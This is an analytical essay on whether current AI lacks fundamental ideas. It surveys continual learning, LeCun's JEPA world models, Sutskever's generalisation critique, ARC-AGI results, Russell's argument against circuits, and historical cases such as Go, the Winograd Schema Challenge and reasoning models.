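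Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought that simple retraining with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems. In his view, people learn a job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and models could do the same through reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work, and they learn less from each example. But Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. If he is right, AI needs better versions of existing methods rather than a new idea for continual learning.

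Patel's later essay gives an example that supports both of them. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers, keeps learning from over 400 million requests a day, so a company can already update a model from real use. But the tool learns the same thing from everyone, which is what edits people accept. One person's work in one office produces far too little data for this method, although it is enough for a human colleague to learn from. The main issue is therefore sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. Models learn fairly efficiently from what is in their context, but very inefficiently when training changes their weights.

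### Experiments that change the weights

Researchers have tried to get around this by moving what a model learns in its context into its weights. One method, on-policy self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that has the record of a session in its context and a student that does not. The student attempts a task, and for each token it writes, the training program compares the probabilities the two copies assign. The program then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Eventually the student should behave as if it had been through the session. Patel likes this method because it needs no outside check on the answer and gives feedback on every token, whereas standard reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt.

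*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports that the developers of on-policy self-distillation claim it allows nearly seamless continual learning without catastrophic forgetting. Later work in 2026 is less favourable. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a newer method designed to avoid the collapse of self-distillation during prolonged training. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examines the limits of self-distillation, and its title warns against assuming that more feedback means better learning. It also cites growing evidence that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than other kinds of further training, apparently because the model learns from its own attempts. But *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (October 2026) reports better results from an off-policy method, which learns from data that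 the current model didn't produce. Researchers have plenty of ideas but haven't settled on which of them works.

Self-distillation also depends on the teacher having learned the right lesson during the session. *CLaaS* instead updates a model's weights using feedback on what it does in deployment, and retrains it on earlier experiences to limit forgetting. The survey describes TTRL, in which a model answers the same question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. This requires no human marking, but it could reinforce a mistake the model makes most of the time.

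Google's Nested Learning changes the design of the network itself. Behrouz and colleagues point out that the part of a transformer that handles the context changes with every token, while the part that holds long-term knowledge never changes after training. They propose adding parts that change at speeds in between. The faster parts adapt sooner but also forget sooner, and the network can partly recover what they lose from the slower parts. The team built a model called Hope this way and tested it on tasks such as learning a new language, adding new categories and answering questions about unfamiliar documents.

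The magazine Transformer reports that Hope beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But Hope had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro is estimated to have around a trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the magazine that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made a model "forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the data for Hope, and the tests didn't show whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Liu thinks that human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve, without overwriting what it already knows. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, said he doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

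Some people at the leading companies were more hopeful. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. As of late November, Patel did not think anyone had done so.

### Why Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away. His new forecast doesn't rest on any advance in continual learning. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video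 editor", an example he had also used in June 2025.

Patel still thinks something is missing, but he no longer expects it to hold AI up for long, because he has changed his mind about how quickly AI can do AI research. He was impressed by AI's sudden success in mathematics and by evidence that it already speeds up work at the leading companies. He argues that AI research consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results, the kind of work current models do best. Once models match the best human researchers, he expects them to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The *AI 2027* author had made much the same argument in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, and gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028 instead of 2032.

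Patel's forecast depends on whether automated researchers can improve a kind of learning that is slow to test. In his essay on learning at work, he had argued that models improve fastest where they can practise thousands of times on identical copies of a task, and that nobody can copy a court case or a new business this way. He now suggests quicker tests, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. A method that does well on these might also learn a job over six months. He notes that past advances have spread beyond their first use. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. But in both cases developers had plenty of examples or quick ways to check an answer, and an employee learning a job often has neither.

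## Are world models or better generalisation missing?

Frequent retraining would not help a model much if it generalised poorly from its experience. Some well-known researchers think poor generalisation is the deeper problem, but they disagree about its cause and so about what to look for.

### LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on deep learning (introduction to *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika, 2026), thinks AI lacks a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. In *World Models*, his slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He told the audience that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are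 smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

One way to build a world model is to train a network on video to predict every pixel of the next frame. But most of those pixels are unpredictable and unimportant. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a driver doesn't need to know. If training penalises every wrong pixel, the network has to use capacity on the leaves, and if it can make only one prediction, it tends to produce a blurred average of the possibilities.

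LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Mila's *Yann Lecun*, a page listing his publications, describes JEPAs as predicting "in representation space rather than pixel space". Suppose *x* is what a robot's camera sees now, *a* is the robot's next action and *y* is what the camera sees afterwards. An encoder *f* turns *x* into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a second encoder *f*′ does the same for *y*. A predictor *g* then takes *f*(*x*) and the action and guesses *f*′(*y*). Training reduces the loss

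*L* = ‖*g*(*f*(*x*), *a*) − *f*′(*y*)‖² + *λR*

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the real one. Because the loss doesn't compare pixels, the encoders can leave out the leaves.

The encoders are also free to leave out everything else. If both turned every picture into the same list of numbers, the predictor would always be right, but the representations would contain no information about the pictures. Researchers call this collapse, and the term *R*, with its weight *λ*, is there to prevent it. In one version, *R* takes the standard deviation *σ* of each number in the representation over a batch of pictures and adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − *σ*). A collapsed encoder has a *σ* of 0 for every number, so each adds the full penalty of 1. A further penalty reduces duplication among the numbers. Other versions omit *R* and make *f*′ a slow-moving average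 of *f*, which also works in practice, although the reasons are less clear.

A robot can plan with such a model by encoding a picture of its goal and trying out sequences of actions in the predictor. It carries out the first action of the sequence that should end closest to the goal, then looks again and makes a new plan. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's team released in June 2025, learned from over a million hours of internet video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data then used it to pick up objects and put them in the right place 65 to 80% of the time. The model needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a rival that generated video. But the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, such as grasping a cup before moving it, so the model did not work out those steps itself.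 On simple control tasks, LeWorldModel, a 2026 successor with only about 15 million parameters, plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks.

These are good results for a small research programme, and they suggest that predicting representations is an efficient way to plan short physical movements. They don't show that language models have no world model. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a small network only to predict the next move in records of the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Token prediction had produced a world model, though of a very small world. LeCun could reply that no text describes a kitchen as completely as a list of moves describes an Othello game.

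If he is right, he already published the missing idea in 2022, but the field lacks a demonstration that a large JEPA can do things that other large models can't.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is less specific about the remedy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means doing well in situations that differ from those in training.

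Sutskever was trying to explain why models that did well on difficult tests were less useful than their scores suggested. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug in a program but introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model fixes it and brings back the old one. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but developers train models like the first, with even more practice, because they collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

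Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but couldn't discuss them freely.

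The examples are convincing evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence about its cause. People may have evolved general abilities, such as handling language and imagining objects in space, that they later used for mathematics. The second student also has about 20 years of other experience before those 100 hours begin.

Models still make the kind of mistake Sutskever described. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had overlooked a changed detail and answered a more familiar question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. But in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and over-practised students don't usually solve famous open problems. Training on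 mathematics evidently generalises a long way within mathematics. Sutskever's claim is now more plausible as a claim about how well that training carries over to other work, where developers can't generate and check practice problems as easily.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, proposed a way to measure this in 2019. He argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Put very simply, a system's score is an average, over many tasks, of

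generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has been exposed to since. Suppose two systems both start with 10 units of priors and reach the same skill on the same task, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90. Skill is divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 20 for the first system and 100 for the second, so the first counts as five times as intelligent on that task.

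Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to hold priors roughly constant. They need only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new one. Here is the new grid from an early puzzle, with its solution:

```
Input        Output

# . #        # . #   . . .   # . #
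# . #        # . #   . . .   # . #
# # .        # # .   . . .   # # .

             # . #   . . .   # . #
             # . #   . . .   # . #
             # # .   . . .   # # .

             # . #   # . #   . . .
             # . #   # . #   . . .
             # # .   # # .   . . .
```

In the example pairs, a 3 × 3 grid becomes a 9 × 9 grid. Each coloured square becomes a small copy of the whole input, and each empty square becomes an empty block. Simply making the picture three times bigger would not match the examples, because each coloured square would become a solid block. The new grid has six coloured squares, so the solution has six copies. Most people see this within a minute or so, even though they have never seen the rule before.

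Language models were very bad at these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored zero, and after an enormous increase in scale, GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length, then reached 76% in December 2024. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has since released two harder versions.

| Version | Task | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
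| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind pairs of grids | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | Over 90% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Find harder rules, often several at once | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Work out the rules and goal of a game by playing it | 0.51% (best model, March 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2), or 100% with the developer's own memory system (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

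The contest scores on ARC-AGI-2 come from systems that run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner's computing cost was 20 cents per puzzle, and argues that current models' reasoning was still limited by the knowledge they already had. Commercial models scored higher but cost more to run. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle and 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro at $30. The 2026 offline winner scored higher than all of these. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the top score came from the hidden part of the test.

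ARC-AGI-3 resembles ordinary learning more closely. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need when they first see the game. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July the best verified score was only 7.78%.

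Much of the improvement that followed came from changes to the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues went further with Schema, a system that has a model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the team replayed the lowest-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. Even so, much of what had looked like an inability to learn was a lack of memory and method, which engineers could supply.

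GPT-6 Astra needed less help. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median among people who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

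Sutskever complained that models need far more practice than people, but this model needs less. The comparison counts only what happens inside the game, though. Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge and experience, and GPT-6 Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Developers can also train models on similar games. The result is therefore strong evidence that a trained model can pick up a simple new skill efficiently, but it reveals little about how efficiently the model acquired that ability. The 99.9% run also cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. McCarthy, who judged understanding by how little computation a task took, would probably have said that an idea was still missing.

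ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and doesn't claim that Astra has it. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal. According to Faisal, the organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas and not only apply known ones.

The contest also gives some evidence about what kind of idea it took to get this far. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It uses an open-source language model, and groups of agents write candidate programs for solving a puzzle, test them and revise the answers. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices in design and training, none of them decisive.

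### Russell's objection to circuits

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who called the vast investments in scaling misplaced, argues on more theoretical grounds that the usual kind of neural network is a circuit, and that circuits are a bad language for general concepts. Signals in a feedforward circuit pass through a fixed series of layers and never loop back. In their textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig point out that the rules of chess take a page or two in first-order logic, which can make a statement about every piece and square at once, but thousands of pages in propositional logic, which needs a separate statement for each case. Similarly, a circuit without loops needs separate wiring for each case. Training it then takes many examples, and it may learn only the cases that the examples cover.

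Groups of stones in Go are an example. Two stones of the same colour belong to the same group if they are neighbours along the lines of the board or if a chain of neighbouring stones of that colour connects them. The opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A short program can follow a chain of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of layers, so it is likely to learn common group shapes instead.

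In 2022, researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. The program learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then to surround that group. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the group, and it lost more than 97% of the games, though it was playing at a superhuman level by any ordinary standard. The trick was simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

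This is what we would expect if Russell is right, since a program that really had the concept of a group would handle a ring like any other group. A more mundane explanation is that KataGo learned by playing itself and hardly ever saw such rings, in which case the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. Researchers tried this, and also tried replacing the network with a transformer, but newly trained attackers beat every defence they tested, mostly with variations on the ring. More varied training might still work, but these results make the missing-data explanation less convincing.

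It's harder to extend the argument to language models that reason, because the limit on the number of steps applies to each token. When a model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, the whole model runs again with that result as part of its input, so a chain of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 passes in sequence. To decide whether two stones are connected, it could list the stones it had already checked and carry on from the last one. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that, on standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that has to answer at once can't reliably tell whether two points in a network of any size are connected. They also showed that if it can first write out a number of steps that grows as some fixed power of the problem's length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way.

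So Russell is right about the circuit, but putting it in a loop removes the limit in principle. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that training can find something useful. ARC Prize was struck by Astra's notes, which turned an unfamiliar game into logical rules and a compact shorthand the model had devised. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Schema has models write the rules as programs, and Frieder's agents keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. In each case the system expresses the general concept in text or code, where Russell would expect it to be compact, and uses the circuit to read and write it.

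Case and Danger take the symbolic side of this further in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program has no neural network and searches for short rules that explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, and scored 31.53% when combined with the previous year's winning neural network. The program's own score is far below 91%, but it's remarkable for 30 seconds of work per puzzle on an ordinary processor, and it supports Russell's view that the right language can make learning much more efficient.

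### What the best models still get wrong

Writing out steps helps only if the model has the facts right, and models often get facts wrong when they have to read them from a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions, in 136 families of four that differ only in details. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools and asked each question six times.

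The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right. The researchers also estimated how often each model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, and Astra's rate was 92.4%. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did better because it made most of its errors on the same few questions every time. The other models were less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single answers and 63.0% on whole families.

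Visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers. The models mostly misjudged a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). This is partly because 58% of the questions included a picture, but extra reasoning also helped much less on these. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning down from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on families of mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. This is probably because the network converts the picture into numbers before it starts to reason, and reasoning can't recover details lost in the conversion.

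Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, because in nearly every family they answered at least one question correctly at least once. That test is generous, since one right answer out of 16 is enough to pass. Their better evidence is that a model which failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. But different models tended to fail the same question. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong, and the models failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined. People would hardly notice the difference between the four questions. This looks like the poor generalisation that Sutskever described, in models a year newer than the ones he was talking about.

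Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy things. On the 136 original questions in the final exam, the human volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' scores on the full set. But in the larger pool of draft questions, people were most accurate on vision, where the models were weakest, and least accurate on mathematics and symbols.

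Other tests find a wider gap in vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on intuitive visual reasoning. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

LeCun's theory fits these results, since he has long said that current methods handle images and video badly. But if scaling and ordinary improvements can't fix the problem, as his theory holds, progress should be slow, and it has been fast. On the vision families in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. The companies haven't said what they changed, so a new idea could be behind either jump, but both came quickly.

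## Were ideas once said to be missing really needed?

Other well-known researchers named ideas that AI lacked before LeCun did. In the lecture slides where he dismissed bigger neural networks, McCarthy (2004) said that Go programs were weak because they lacked one idea. In 2007 he wrote that common-sense reasoning needed new ideas too. Computers are now far better at both, so we can check whether they needed the ideas he had in mind. More recently, many respondents to AAAI's survey expected multi-step reasoning to need symbolic techniques.

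### Go

Chess programs like Deep Blue look ahead through possible moves and replies, then score the resulting positions with a formula called an evaluation function. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a decent first estimate. Nothing so simple works in Go, where a player with less territory may have the better position and a stone can affect the game hundreds of moves later. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 review, says that the best evaluation functions known for Go judged positions at a beginner's level. Go also has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, so looking at every possible sequence of eight moves means examining about 700,000 times as many positions as in chess.

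McCarthy thought that people divide a Go position into smaller ones, analyse each separately and then consider how they interact. He thought both Go and chess programs lacked this ability. In his slides he called it "spatial parallelism" and said that work on it had hardly started.

The solution was a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006 and which can work without an evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays many quick games from it to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and counts how many it wins. It keeps the results in a tree of positions. In each round, it follows the most promising moves from the current position to the edge of the tree and plays out the rest of the game. It then adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree, and adds one new position.

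To decide which move is most promising, a common version of the method gives each one a score of

*W*/*N* + *C* √(ln *T* / *N*)

Here *N* is how often the program has tried the move, *W* is how many of those games it won, *T* is the number of games it has played from that position, and *C* is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose it has won 48 of 80 games with one move and 11 of 20 with another. The first move has the better record, 0.60 against 0.55. But if *C* is 1, the scores are 0.84 and 1.03, so the program tries the second move next.

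Before 2006, the strongest programs ranked 6 kyu on a popular Go server. By the time of the review, a program called Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher, which put it in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. Faster computers probably explain little of this improvement, since they had helped the older programs so little over three decades.

AlphaGo then combined the search with neural networks, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a policy network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from games between people. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Next, they trained a value network to predict the winner, using 30 million positions from separate games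 of self-play. During a game, the policy network directed the search towards plausible moves. The program judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played from that position.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, a result experts had thought was at least a decade away. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

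More hardware helped much less than better methods. A version of AlphaGo with over 20 times as many processors won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, an advantage of roughly one amateur rank. Even without looking ahead, the policy network trained through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11%.

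McCarthy was right that Go needed a new method, but wrong about which one. Nobody programmed AlphaGo to divide the board into smaller positions. Its networks may have learned to do something similar, since they combine information from small overlapping areas of the board. But the ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudged suggest that such networks don't learn quite the same concepts as people. McCarthy had allowed for this kind of success in the slides, where he said that a learning system might reach human level without giving anyone the understanding he was looking for.

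Monte Carlo tree search is harder to judge, but I would count it as a new principle, even though its parts were old. A researcher had tried random games in Go by 1993, and the mathematics of balancing promising options against untried ones dates from 1985. But combining the two replaced the part of the older programs that had held them back, and no amount of computing power expected at the time would have done the same.

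### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of questions about pronouns. One of them begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," and asks what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The examiner picks one question at random from each such pair, so a program that ignores the word that differs will get about half of them right.

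In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern excluded questions that a program could answer from word associations, such as whether women or pills are pregnant. They thought that a successful program would need knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else, and that the likeliest way to supply it was McCarthy's approach of writing it down in a formal language. But they wrote "so be it" if statistics from large collections of text worked better.

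The only competition took place in 2016. The best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge and did no better than chance. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collect later results on a standard set of 273 questions:

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules that look up relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
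| 2018 | Language models of an older design | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on thousands of similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without training for the test | 88.3% |

People answered 92.1% correctly in a study that used 143 of these questions. A language model can take the test without being given any rules about containers. It compares two versions of the sentence, one with "the trophy" in place of "it" and one with "the suitcase", and picks the one it gives the higher probability.

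The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is fairly close to a pure test of scaling. The design was nearly the same, but GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters and learned from much more text. This closed most of the gap with people. But the methods of 2011 would probably not have been enough at any affordable size, because the transformer did not exist until 2017. Whether the challenge needed a new idea therefore depends on whether we start from the methods of 2011 or from GPT-2.

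Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's designers, argue that the programs passed it without acquiring common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would find brute-force tricks for this one kind of question. Other researchers later found that 37 of the 273 questions were easy to answer from word associations after all. A separate team argued that lax scoring, flawed questions, and answers leaked into the training text had inflated the scores, which fell significantly when the team corrected for these problems. Models that chose the right answer often failed to choose the right explanation for it.

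The 37 easy questions can't account for much, because a program that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. The other criticisms are more serious, but Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the second team studied systems trained specifically for the task, which leaves out GPT-3. The problem with explanations has largely gone away, since any current chatbot can explain why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase.

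They were right that success on a narrow test did not prove the models had general common sense. Their doubt that it was progress towards common sense at all now looks too pessimistic. The best models get almost everything right in *Humanity's First Exam*, and most of the mistakes are visual. Language models have acquired a great deal of common sense from text and further training, without the formal theory McCarthy wanted.

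### Multi-step reasoning

Early language models were bad at problems that take several steps, partly because they answered immediately. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could get a model to write out its steps. This raised the score of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57% on a set of school mathematics problems, but small models gained little or nothing.

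The next step was to train models to reason well. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later. DeepSeek's program has the model attempt each question several times and checks the final answers automatically. In the simplest version, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program then gives each attempt an advantage of

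*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the average reward for that question and *s* is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Its score on a difficult competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. During training, the model's answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches when it got stuck, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

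Reinforcement learning was an old method, and the formula suggests one reason this did not happen earlier. If a model gets every attempt wrong, all the rewards equal the average and it learns nothing from the question. The method works only once a model can sometimes solve the problem by luck, which larger models with better pre-training do more often. When DeepSeek tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1-Zero, the model scored only 47% on the same competition.

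Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning may add less than it seems. When they let the original models try a question hundreds of times, the models solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce good solutions they could already produce occasionally. That is still very useful, because it saves people from reading through hundreds of answers to find the right one.

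Here a modest change was enough, once scaling had produced models that could benefit from it. AI proved famous open problems in 2026, so it is hard to argue that multi-step reasoning is still missing in mathematics. Researchers who expected symbolic techniques to matter can point out that the program checking the answers is often symbolic, as are the proof checkers that mathematicians now use with these models. But the model does most of its reasoning in ordinary language. The method is less useful where no program can check the answer, so its success in mathematics doesn't show whether reasoning about, say, a business decision needs something else.

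### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's essay on the history of AI, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), gives one explanation for these results. He argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if the available computation were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems. This helps at first, but over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available and general methods overtake theirs. In his notes on the essay, Nielsen identifies the general methods as search and learning.

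Sutton's first example is chess, where many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. He says they were dismayed when deep search beat the world champion in 1997. The Winograd Schema Challenge fits the same pattern, since programs with explicit knowledge did badly and language models trained on raw text did well.

The essay gives good advice about what kind of idea to look for, but it doesn't show that more computing power makes new ideas unnecessary. Deep Blue's kind of search was also a general method that could use more computation, but it never worked well in Go. Monte Carlo tree search, the transformer and reinforcement learning on checkable answers are general methods too, and somebody had to invent them or find out how to make them work.

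Sutton's lesson may also apply more to some problems than to others. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), who reprinted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks what range of problems it holds for. In all three cases, the method had a source of experience that was easy to get. Go programs could play themselves, language models had the internet, and reasoning models had questions with answers that a computer could check. An AI learning an unfamiliar job has much less experience to learn from, so the lesson is less reassuring about continual learning than about mathematics.

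### How far the old cases apply to today's claims

In each of the three cases, sceptics had a point about the methods of the time but were mostly wrong about what would replace them. Kocijan and colleagues similarly conclude from their own experience that we should not assume a machine must do a task the way people do. This pattern is a reason to take LeCun's claim that current methods are weak at vision more seriously than his claim that predicting representations is the answer. However, three cases are not many, and they have other problems as evidence.

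New methods look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Both main parts of Monte Carlo tree search were available by 1993, but researchers took another 13 years to combine them. A change that looks modest afterwards can take a long time to find, so my judgments of each idea's size are a poor guide to how long the next one will take to find.

Success on a test can also be misleading. The Winograd pronoun questions covered little of what people mean by common sense, and ARC-AGI-3 may likewise cover little of what people mean by learning. But critics who dismissed the Winograd results because the test was narrow missed a real sign of progress.

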